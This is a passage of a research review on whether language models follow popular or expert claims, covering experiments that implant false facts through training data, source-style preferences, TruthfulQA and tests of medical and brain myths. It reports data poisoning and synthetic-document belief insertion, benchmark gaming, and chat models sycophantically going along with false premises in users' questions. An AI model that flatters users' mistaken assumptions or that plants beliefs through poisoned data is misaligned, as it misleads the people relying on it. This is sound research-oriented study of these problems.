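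Real false claims often conflict with other things people have written, such as reports of trials. Krestnikov simulated this by adding calculations that checked the results of the false rule. The correct solution then beat the false one in 60% to 71% of pairs, depending on the model's size, compared with 47% to 51% without the checks. This test used only pairwise comparison, which can exaggerate a preference. Still, it suggests that evidence in the corpus against a coherent error can reduce how often a model favors that error. Such evidence is scarcest for historical and political questions that trials can't settle.

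Popular writers do not always make the same error. One may blame seed oils for inflammation, another for obesity and a third for cancer, which spreads the false claims over several answers. Specialists can also disagree about how much to hedge, so the side whose claims are more consistent may just be the one with the simpler message.

### Repeating false claims to a trained model

Krestnikov's models had learned no facts before training on contradictory claims. Chatbot developers often continue training a model that already gets many facts right. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested how much false text it takes to change such a model's answers. They paired 52 simple facts with false alternatives, for example that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. They wrote both versions in the styles of encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic papers,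 then continued training models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on this text alone.

When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% the figure was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. Typically 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither the true nor the false version. If we assume this share was always 30% and exclude those answers, false answers made up about 7% to 13% of the rest when 10% of the statements were false, 39% to 47% at 50%, and 79% to 91% at 90% or more. The models came close to copying the frequencies in the new text, even though they had already learned the right answers in earlier training.

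The change was more abrupt for individual facts, with a model usually keeping the correct answer for a long stretch of training and then switching quickly. When all the statements were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. When asked in Russian about what they had read in English, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but more of their replies were unclear and fewer repeated the false claim.

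The models' answers changed most on concrete, everyday facts and less on specialised facts and those tied to a particular date. This is surprising, because the everyday facts had probably appeared far more often in the models' earlier training text. Part of the reason may be that the false alternatives to them were plausible. For example, some of the false passages about hockey describe street hockey, which people do play with a ball. The experiment also used few facts and no unrelated text, so it probably exaggerates the effect the same statements would have in a normal corpus.

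In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and tested whether it would apply a false claim in other tasks as well as repeat it. For each of 24 false claims, they had another model write 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that treated the claim as true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and continued training the model on the mixture. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked the trained model for work such as a program for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs, and had a second model argue against the claim.

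The false facts fell into four groups:

| Group | Example | How well the claim took hold |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Well; often plausible before training |
| Events before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Well |
| Technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Well in most tests |
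| Obvious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Unevenly; often failed under scrutiny |

After training on the false law of gravity, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. For most of the other claims, the model defended what it had learned, even when the researchers told it that its recent training had contained something false. Giving a different model more time to reason didn't do much to correct its answers. In one case, its reasoning included the usual temperature for baking cakes, 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

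The more plausible claims began to take hold with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions in a full training run. The obvious falsehoods needed more documents. The false documents came at the end of training and concentrated on one subject, so the same number scattered through a whole corpus could have much less effect.

Slocum and colleagues also varied how many different documents they used to teach a claim. With the amount of training fixed, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well for plausible claims as using 40,000 different ones. But for one obvious falsehood, the model's acceptance rate fell from 80% to 50% when they repeated only 2,000 documents. Writing the documents from many different prompts hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to use the claim in related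 tasks. Sixty copies of one newspaper column might therefore be enough to teach a model to repeat a claim, but sixty different articles would do more to make it reason from that claim.

The model also accepted the claim more often when the researchers removed contradictions between the documents and made them support the claim more directly. The apparent standing of the people and institutions named in the documents made little difference. The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training.

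Training a model on text that denies a claim can make the model more likely to treat the claim as true. In *Negation Neglect*, researchers trained models on documents that told an invented story, such as Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, while repeatedly warning that it was false. After this training, a large model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, treated such stories as true in 88.6% of its answers on average, up from 2.5%. Models identified the claims as false when the same documents were in the prompt. A fact-checker who quotes a myth about seed oils to reject it may therefore make later models more likely to treat the myth as true, although real fact-checks usually also explain what is true.

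Studies of data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants text in a training corpus, similarly show that targeted additions can have lasting effects on a model's behaviour. Krestnikov notes that the planted material is usually coordinated and consistent, like his false rule.

A true answer's frequency in the original corpus doesn't seem to protect it from such pressure. The everyday facts in Churina and colleagues' experiment were common but easy to change, whereas the law of gravity held up better in Slocum and colleagues' tests. A likely reason is that a false law of gravity conflicts with much of what a model has learned about planets, falling objects and physics, while calling a puck a ball conflicts with very little. Slocum and colleagues also tested the false claim that children dream in black and white, which few other facts contradict. The claim that seed oils cause inflammation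 is more like the dream claim than the false law of gravity, because the evidence against it is mostly in the specialist literature. A model trained on little of that literature would have learned little that conflicts with the claim.

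## Training experiments with signs of who is speaking

In most of the experiments on frequency, true and false claims came in the same styles, so a model could not tell careful writers from careless ones. On the web, a cardiologist and a fitness blogger use different words, make different numbers of spelling mistakes and publish on different sites. According to the theory of the training loss, when a prompt contains such cues, the model predicts the claims that appeared with similar cues in training. The cues could also affect how much a model learns from each text. Claims in the texts it learns more from would then have an advantage even when a question gives no hint of who is speaking, which would give experts extra weight if those texts were theirs.

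### Conflicting biographies in different styles

To test the effect of writing style, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer, then made a second version of each person with all five details changed. To compare two styles, they wrote five texts about one version in the first style and five about the other version in the second style. For example, a newspaper-style text says Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing, while a novel-style text begins "Once upon a time" and says she was born in Paris.

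The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a 2023 model, on both sets of texts. They then gave it pairs of short statements, one from each version, and counted how often it gave the higher probability to the statement in a particular style. A model with no preference would score 50%.

| Comparison | Pairs won by the style named first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
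| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The model favored formal styles over informal ones but did not favor scientific reports over newspapers. This preference would lead it to favor a cardiologist's claims over a forum user's, but not over a newspaper columnist's.

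The averages combine very different results. Newspapers beat novels in 80.1% of pairs about birth dates but only 55.0% of pairs about employers. Because the score doesn't measure how much more probable the winning statement was, and both versions appeared equally often in training, the experiment can't show how many extra copies of a claim a formal style could outweigh.

Li and colleagues rewrote the short test statements in the style of a novel to check whether the model preferred the newspaper version only because the statements looked more like newspaper text. It still preferred the newspaper version 64.8% of the time. Pythia, another English model of similar size, preferred newspapers to social media in 77.3% of pairs, and two Chinese models that the researchers trained on Chinese texts did so in 57.2% and 60.1%. Larger Pythia models had stronger preferences.

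### Trust as agreement with other texts

Li and colleagues suggest that models acquire these preferences by comparing texts. Many claims appear more than once in the pre-training data. Texts in some styles agree with the rest of the corpus more often than texts in others, and the model learns to associate those styles with agreement. When two claims later conflict, the model learns more from the one written in such a style.

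To test this account, the researchers invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, so that the model would have no earlier preference between them. They also divided the invented people into two sets. For each person in the evidence set, the training data contained one text attributed to a newspaper in group A, a conflicting text attributed to one in group B, and several texts with no source. In one version of the data, nine of every ten unattributed texts agreed with group A. For each person in the test set, the data contained only the two conflicting texts, one from each group. The model could favor group A on these people only by applying what it had learned from the evidence set.

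When the unattributed texts were evenly split, the model had almost no preference on the test set. The more these texts favored one group, the more often the model chose that group's version. The same effect appeared when every text cited the same newspaper and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. The preference took time to develop, and when the split was nine to one, it levelled off after about ten passes through the data.

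The researchers then used the same method on real styles. After training with evidence that supported newspapers and novels equally, the model no longer preferred newspapers. When the evidence favored novels nine to one, the model preferred novels. The novel-style texts were no easier to read than before, so it is less likely that the original preference arose only because facts are easier to extract from newspaper prose.

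However, these results all come from further training of a finished model. Li and colleagues could not afford to vary the original pre-training data, so they showed that agreement can create, erase and reverse a preference, but not that it created the preference they first measured. They also caution that the results may not apply to real text.

### When specialists correct the majority

If models learn to weight sources this way, they favor sources that agree with most of the training text. Specialists then gain weight when most other writers already repeat their claims, which is when the extra weight matters least, and lose weight when they correct a common mistake.

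But specialists and the public agree about most things. A paper on linoleic acid also states what cholesterol is, which drugs lower it and how arteries clog, and other texts confirm nearly all of these claims. From them, a model could learn to associate the paper's style or its journal's name with reliable claims, and so give more weight to the one claim that most people dispute.

Whether this works depends on how finely the model keeps its records. Suppose a cardiology journal and a wellness blog each make 100 claims that other texts also discuss, ten of them about diet. These invented figures show how many of the claims agree with most other texts:

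| | Journal | Blog |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 94 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Diet only | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A model that learns one level of trust for each source will favor the journal on seed oils, but one that learns a separate level for each subject will favor the blog, because the journal's corrections are concentrated in the subject where the public is wrong. Li and colleagues' experiments don't show which is more realistic, because all their claims were biographical details. Larger models might be able to keep more detailed records, so they would not necessarily favor the journal more.

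### Learning which news source to follow

Real sources are rarely always right or always wrong, so Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) varied how reliable a source was in *Taken out of context*. Their training data gave two different descriptions of each of 60 invented chatbots, one attributed to TechNews and one to BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained descriptions with no source, which matched one of the two. The researchers measured TechNews's reliability by how often these unattributed descriptions matched its own. They then asked the model, the largest version of GPT-3 from 2020, what the other 20 chatbots did.

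| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was 75% reliable, the model followed it much more than 75% of the time. This doesn't require a special preference for reliable sources, because a model that gives TechNews's description a probability of 0.75 will choose it every time if it always gives its most likely answer. When neither source was more reliable, the model still leaned slightly towards TechNews, possibly by chance or because chatbots are a technology subject.

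The model only had to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues got inconclusive results in early tests where it had to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described. The data were also far simpler than the web, where no two sources cover all the same subjects and many texts don't name a source.

### A good reputation can outweigh the evidence

The experiment with random tags by Krasheninnikov and colleagues shows more clearly that a source's record can change how a model learns. The model learned more from new statements when they had the tag that had previously been reliable. The statements gave random aliases to 4,000 famous people, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and the questions referred to the people by alias.

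The model learned more from the new statements that carried the reliable tag, although doing so didn't reduce the training loss at this stage because the statements came without questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, meaning that ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later texts.

They also tested tags that were only partly reliable. Statements with one tag were true for 95% of people, and statements with the other were false for 95%. The model learned more from false statements with the reliable tag than from true statements with the unreliable one, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false statements. If models treat real sources similarly, a respected journal's occasional mistake could have more influence than a forum user's correction of it.

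The model's preference, once formed, seemed to affect what the model stored, not which stored facts it used when answering. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state during a question could not identify which tag had accompanied the alias in training. The researchers did find one difference in the training updates. Training on a statement with the reliable tag tended to change the model's weights in a similar direction to training on the matching questions, so learning the statement also helped the model answer them. The researchers do not know why training produced this alignment.

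The effect became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters and grew in larger ones. It weakened when the models processed more examples before each update. It appeared only when the person's name came last or, in one test, between the tag and the alias. In one test, the model learned more from a new tag than from the reliable one, which the researchers can't explain. The language models were also small by current standards.

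Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could gain undeserved trust if enough texts consistently support them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* offers a compatible interpretation of these experiments and Berglund's, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because that would explain other training data. If so, a thousand websites that repeat one another could make each other look reliable.

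That explanation in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) is an interpretation of earlier results. It doesn't settle whether the models represent reliability itself or have only learned to respond differently to particular tags.

### Junk text and site names

A source may also be worth learning from because its facts come up again. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and calculated how much information the models stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit.

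They then mixed the biographies with junk, at seven junk tokens for every useful one. The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared twice. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times in training, but the models' capacity for useful facts fell about twentyfold. Longer training made up for much of the loss. With 1,000 exposures to each useful fact, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. Junk about just 1,000 people, repeated in many variations, did not reduce capacity, presumably because the models soon learned it and had little left to store.

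When the researchers put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, the loss of capacity at 100 exposures shrank from twentyfold to twofold. With 300 exposures, it disappeared. They compare the token to a site name such as wikipedia.org. Without the token, nothing in a biography shows whether its subject will appear again. The model can learn that texts with the token contain recurring facts and store those facts first, without being told what the token means.

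The useful biographies were repeated more often than the junk but were no more accurate. By this standard, a website that repeats a popular myth is a useful source, while a paper with a finding nobody else mentions resembles junk. Site names would probably help the specialist literature most where reviews and textbooks repeat individual papers' findings.

### Training on real text with web addresses

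Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site name before the text of each real web page for the first 90% of training. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests after training on 160 billion tokens. A model trained without site names averaged 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Site names also helped at three other model sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, though the researchers trained only one model in each condition.

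When the researchers replaced each site's name with a random string, the average score was again 56.7%. The model benefited from labels showing which pages came from the same site, even when nothing identified that site as, for example, Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may learn which sites are useful and give them priority, as Allen-Zhu and Li propose, or the labels may help it organise its knowledge better without any assessment of a site's quality. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

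They also put a site name before each test question, without giving the model any examples to follow.

| Site name before the question | Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | Elementary science (OpenBookQA) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The model's answers therefore depended partly on which site it was imitating. But Fact Monster contains many short factual questions, so its name may have helped because the test questions resembled the site's, rather than because the model had learned that the site was accurate.

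Later work suggests that labels have to be specific to speed up training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but that some other labels did not speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports the same reduction for detailed labels and no noticeable gain from coarse ones. If specificity also affects which sources a model copies, marking a page only as "academic" might have little effect, while naming the journal might help.

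Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden characteristics of a text from a short passage. A model that always receives the source's name can rely on it instead of learning to recognise the source from its writing. This could be a problem for chatbots, because users ask short questions and don't usually name a source.

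### Groups of truthful writers

A model that learned each source's reliability separately would have no basis for predicting whether a new writer is right. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models group writers with similar styles and beliefs into "personas". A model that places a writer in a truthful persona could predict that the writer will be right about other subjects too. They define "truthful" as consistent with what most experts in the field accept.

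They tested this with Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. They trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The share of true answers rose from 39% to 74% when graded automatically and from 32% to 58% when graded by the researchers. Training on false answers instead lowered it to 10% and 7%, respectively. The test questions concerned different facts, so Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model already had many of the right answers and had learned to imitate a more truthful kind of writer. Truthfulness also improved on subjects such as health, law and nutrition when the researchers left them out of the training.

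Part of the gain may come from the model learning to answer "no" more often, since many of the questions contain a false assumption. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which could be chance. Training on false answers still lowered it to 31%.

Joshi and colleagues also trained a small model on arithmetic by invented authors. Each equation began with a letter identifying its author. Each of the four operation symbols had two possible meanings, one of which the researchers had randomly labelled true. Some authors used only three of the symbols in training, and the researchers tested which meaning the model used for the fourth in those authors' equations.

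One of these authors had used the true meaning of all three symbols. If the data also contained two authors who nearly always used the true meanings of all four, the model predicted that the new author would use the true meaning of the fourth. In another version of the data, the authors who used all four symbols were each truthful about only two, with little overlap. The model then predicted that the new author would use the false meaning of the fourth symbol, because the most similar author did.

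Like the authors in the second version, specialists such as cardiologists and tax lawyers are reliable about different things. But specialists also share a formal style, which could lead a model to group them together. A model that grouped texts by this style would also include the article that recommends beef tallow and text from any company that can imitate academic prose.

Because the researchers assigned the label "true" at random, a model could learn a persona equally well from a group that shares the same misconceptions. The experiment explains how a model can distinguish careful writers from careless ones, but not why it would imitate the careful ones when a question contains no sign of who is speaking. The model does seem to keep both answers available, since simple classifiers could recover the true and the false result from its internal state, whichever author it was imitating.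 Post-training might therefore change which answer a chatbot gives without teaching it anything new.

### Larger and newer models

These experiments mostly used models from 2023 or earlier, and current chatbots are far more capable. The preferences that Li and colleagues and Krasheninnikov and colleagues found grew with model size. But when Slocum and colleagues taught false claims to a 70-billion-parameter model, it accepted them about equally often whether the training documents attributed them to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody.

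Replacing technical language with everyday language made the model somewhat less likely to accept the claims on some tests. The cause is unclear, because the drop was largest on a test that used highly technical language, and the rewritten documents were also more generic. The documents also all supported the same claim. Famous names may add little when thousands of texts agree, but they may still matter when specialist and popular texts conflict.

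Newer models associate news outlets with different levels of credibility. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compared Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of eight outlets with their treatment by models that process both images and text. The two were correlated, though the models misjudged some outlets. The correlation doesn't show whether the models learned more from the credible outlets' articles during training.

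It also doesn't show where the associations came from. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), which tests source labels in prompts, distinguishes general assumptions about a source from a reputation based on what others report about it. A model could learn such a reputation from people's comments about a source, without comparing the source's claims with other texts. This might lead the model to give specialists' claims more weight even when most writers contradict them, because someone who repeats a myth about seed oils may also write that cardiologists know more about the heart than bloggers do.

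## Tests of finished models where popular and expert answers differ

Outsiders can't control a commercial chatbot's training text, but they can ask the finished model questions on which popular belief and expert judgment differ. The results show whether the model gives the popular answer or the expert one, but not why it does so.

### TruthfulQA

The best-known test of this kind is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 short questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, but the reference answer is that nothing in particular happens. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if a model gives it because people often write it.

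TruthfulQA designed its questions to make the largest version of GPT-3 answer wrongly. It discarded those the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then added 380 more without testing them on the model. The scores therefore measure performance on questions chosen to be hard, not how often a model repeats myths in ordinary use.

The models answered in full sentences, always choosing the most likely next token. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed. The largest GPT-3 model did best, with 58% of its answers true when the prompt encouraged truthfulness. A person with internet access answered 250 of the questions, and 94% of those answers were true.

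With an ordinary prompt, larger versions of GPT-3 gave fewer true answers, a pattern known as inverse scaling.

| Parameters | True answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |

When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version's answer was "You smash a mirror." The largest version's answer was seven years of bad luck. The larger versions gave fewer empty answers and more false ones than the smallest, but at least as many that were both true and informative, as the last column shows. In each of the other three model families, the largest version gave more true and informative answers than the smallest.

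But empty answers can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they had to pick between true and false answers. None of the models did significantly better than guessing on that version.

The prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest GPT-3's share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%, but raised its share of true and informative answers only from 18.2% to 21.4%. The prompt mostly led the model to give noncommittal answers. A prompt that encouraged falsehood lowered the two shares to 12.5% and 10.9%.

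### Copied falsehoods or confusing questions

Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 failed because the questions were oddly worded rather than because it had learned the myths. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. For example, a question about smashing a mirror might become one about smashing a plate. Larger models did better on these matched controls, so the form of the questions probably didn't cause the failures.

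TruthfulQA also tested paraphrases of its original questions. A model that has learned a myth should repeat it however the question is worded, and the scores changed little. The largest GPT-3 still did worse than the smaller ones. The largest model in GPT-Neo/J, a family from other developers, also did worse than its smaller versions, although nobody had selected the questions to make it fail.

These checks make a simple problem with wording unlikely, but none measures how often a myth appears in the training text. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily rule out weaknesses connected with a question's meaning. People who write about what happens when you smash a mirror are often discussing the superstition, and many don't believe it. A model that continues such a text with "seven years of bad luck" may be copying what people usually discuss rather than a common belief.

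### Why later models did better

Lin and colleagues' appendix covers four later models. In the three with results at several sizes, the decline did not continue, and the largest versions improved again. The most informative case is a model from Anthropic, trained to answer as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless replies were always present. Without that extra training, the model showed the same decline as GPT-3. Since the pre-training was the same, the extra training must have made the difference.

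Gopher, a DeepMind model, also improved at its largest size. Its developers had filtered its training text more heavily for high-quality, scientific sources. This is the only hint in these results that more specialist text might help, and it is a weak one because Gopher also differed from GPT-3 in other ways. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that could search the web. Unlike the original GPT-3, larger models of this version gave a higher share of true and informative answers.

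On the multiple-choice version, a straight-line projection for InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human preferences, gave a score of only 48% for a model with 10²⁰ parameters. Lin and colleagues correctly expected faster progress in practice. In January 2025, Evans, Chua and Lin judged in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance.

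Evans and colleagues also report that base models now seem to improve with size. But chat models score substantially higher than base models that do about as well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. The researchers attribute this gap to post-training.

*Safetywashing* (2024) reports a similar pattern. TruthfulQA scores correlated with general ability at 0.81 among chat models and 0.70 among base models, and they rose faster with ability in chat models. General ability therefore accounts for much of the variation between models, and tuning seems to increase its effect.

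Inverse scaling also has causes other than copied falsehoods. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest, described in *Inverse Scaling*, for tasks on which larger models do worse. They awarded prizes to 11 tasks and attributed the decline on only one of them to the imitation of unwanted patterns in training text. Several of the trends reversed in still larger models.

The experiments by Joshi and colleagues suggested that tuning can change which answer a model gives without adding much knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is consistent with this, as GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams before tuning and 74.0% after.

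Tuning can also make a model less truthful. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), tuning on human preferences lowered accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA by 25% on average. Most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples. Whether tuning favors expert answers therefore depends on what the examples contain and what the raters reward. Raters who believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis would probably reward that answer.

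### What the scores leave out

Critics found that a model could do well on TruthfulQA without knowing the answers. The original multiple-choice version had only one right option per question, and many of the wrong ones were paraphrases of each other, so a test-taker could rule out any two that meant the same thing. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that simple rules like this could in theory let a model score 79.6% without seeing the question.

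Evans and colleagues responded with a version that pairs one right answer with one wrong answer. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which the researchers take as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options. This is weak evidence, because guessing between two options is right half the time.

The new version also contains clues to which answers are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple classifier six features of each answer, such as its length and number of negative words, but not the question. The classifier distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, or 62.5% without the count of negative words. According to the paper's web page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

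Some of this is unavoidable in questions about misconceptions, but a chatbot that has learned to contradict common assumptions would score well without weighing any evidence. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a small model that other researchers trained to choose between the answers without seeing the questions. It reached 83% accuracy, though it may have used knowledge as well as style, since "you will have seven years of bad luck" looks false even without the question. Namjoo and colleagues removed pairs until their six features were almost useless, leaving 476 of the 790.

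TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021, so developers can train on them directly. Evans and colleagues note that developers may target TruthfulQA, or questions inspired by it, during post-training. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that some of the reference answers are wrong or outdated.

The sources of the reference answers matter even more for comparing popular and expert influence. The answer about knuckles comes from Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions, and others cite a hospital website and *National Geographic*. Popular writers enjoy correcting many of these myths, so a model could learn the right answers from blogs and encyclopedias without giving any extra weight to the specialist literature.

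### Disputed medical claims and their rebuttals

To find out whether models copy the more common claim, researchers have to count claims in the training text. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, did this for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that magnet therapy relieves arthritis. They searched three open corpora for documents that mentioned both of a claim's key terms, such as "vaccines" and "autism". For each claim, GPT-4o labelled up to 100 documents in which the terms appeared within 200 characters of each other as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear. From these labels, they estimated how many documents in the whole corpus supported the claim, and what share these made up of all documents that supported or opposed it.

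These are some of the estimates for Dolma, the corpus behind an early OLMo model:

| Claim links | Supporting documents | Share of documents taking a side |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and autism | 46,000 | 31% |
| Ivermectin and COVID | 27,000 | 30% |
| Fluoride and cancer | 5,000 | 61% |
| Magnet therapy and arthritis | 330 | 66% |
| Vaccines and microchips | 330 | 4% |

The magnet and microchip claims have the same number of supporting documents, but writers usually accept the magnet claim and reject the microchip claim. When Jia and colleagues asked four small chat models whether there was any evidence that vaccines contain microchips, all four denied it. The researchers could search the training corpus, or an open imitation of it, for three of the models. None of those three denied the magnet claim or the fluoride claim, the two claims with the highest shares of support across the corpora.

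Jia and colleagues conclude that models can repeat a disputed claim that is infrequent in the corpus, if the corpus doesn't debunk it enough. The figures for Dolma imply that about 100,000 documents reject the link between vaccines and autism, while only about 170 reject magnet therapy. A simple count of supporting documents would make the autism claim about 140 times as influential as the magnet claim. But the theory of the training loss predicts that a claim's influence depends on how often writers accept it when they discuss the question. A model that matched the shares of Dolma documents for and against each claim, and always gave its most likely answer, would reject the autism claim and accept the magnet claim.

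Specialists' influence would then depend partly on whether anyone answers a false claim. Doctors and journalists have written a great deal about vaccines and autism. Most specialists will never mention an obscure remedy, so the only people writing about it may be its sellers and admirers. If so, a model could be more reliable on well-known myths than on minor ones.

The statistical support for this is thin. Jia and colleagues scored how far the models went along with each claim. The score correlated at 0.28 with the share of supporting documents and at −0.20 with their number. With only 12 claims, correlations this weak could easily arise by chance. An error in GPT-4o's labels could also change a share considerably, and many documents were unclear, often because they were just long lists of terms. The contrast between magnets and microchips is suggestive, but microchips in vaccines are also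 less plausible than magnets that relieve pain.

The same researchers found a much stronger relation for medical abbreviations, whose meaning people rarely argue about. The more documents used an abbreviation in a given sense, the better models were at interpreting it, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", occurs 10,766 times in a collection of hospital discharge notes but appears in that sense in only 12 Dolma documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model they tested that interpreted it correctly. Raw frequency may be a good guide to whether a model learns an undisputed claim, but for disputed claims the count has to include rebuttals.

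### Myths about the mind and brain

Newer chatbots usually reject well-known myths when asked about them directly. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, tested four models on 50 statements, such as the claim that people are either left-brained or right-brained. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Llama 4 accepted 8% of them, Llama 3.3 accepted 22%, and GPT-4o accepted 24%. In earlier research with the same statements, the figures for people were 51% and 63%.

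All 50 statements counted as false, however, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by testing free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on 16 facts as well as 20 myths about the brain and learning. One myth is that students learn better when teaching matches their preferred style, such as visual or auditory. The models wrongly accepted 26% to 27% of the myths, while most studies of teachers report 40% to 60%. The models also wrongly rejected 6% to 17% of the facts, so their better results on the myths did not come from rejecting everything.

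These models don't copy the average teacher's view of learning styles, but the average teacher didn't write the training text, and people who write about learning styles may often do so to debunk them. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the models they tested may have been trained on more text against the myths than for them, but say they can't check this because most developers keep their training data secret.

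*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) seems to contradict these results, but its main comparison is unreliable. The researchers gave 28 statements about autism to 178 people in Spain and to versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini from May 2025. They report error rates of 36.2% for people and 44.8% for the models. However, they recorded only whether each person agreed with a statement, while they gave each model a percentage of agreement. Their item-by-item results for people also imply an error rate of about 24%, not 36.2%.

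Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel also found that the models did better on widely debunked myths, such as the claim that screens cause autism, than on the idea that autistic people have no empathy. This would fit the idea that rebuttals matter, but the paper doesn't give the models' results for each statement.

### When the question assumes the myth

Models do much worse when a user takes the myth for granted. Richter and colleagues turned each myth into a question that a teacher might ask. For example, a teacher asks for ideas for teaching "my visual learners", which assumes that learning styles matter. The researchers counted a reply as an error if it didn't point out the misconception.

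| Form of the question | Errors on myths |
|---|---|
| Is this statement correct? | 26% to 27% |
| A teacher's question that assumes the myth | 51% to 66% |
| The same question, with a request to correct unsupported assumptions | 14% to 24% |

Asking the models to rely on scientific evidence helped only slightly. The low error rate in the last row shows that they could usually identify the myth but didn't mention it unless the user asked for corrections. Some of these errors are fairly harmless, since a teacher who asks for visual materials can use a good diagram whether or not learning styles are real.

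Jia and colleagues found a similar effect with medical claims. The four general chat models supported a claim in 10% of answers when asked whether there was any evidence for it, and in 31% when asked how the supposed effect worked. Two of the models even gave technical-sounding explanations when asked how vaccines contain microchips, a claim that few documents support.

These results have two plausible explanations. A question that assumes a myth is more likely to come from someone who believes it, so a model may continue with what such people usually say. Post-training may also have taught the models to be agreeable. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* supports the second explanation, reporting that models went along with illogical medical requests even though they had the information to object. Comparing a base model with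 its tuned version on the same loaded questions could help separate the two explanations.

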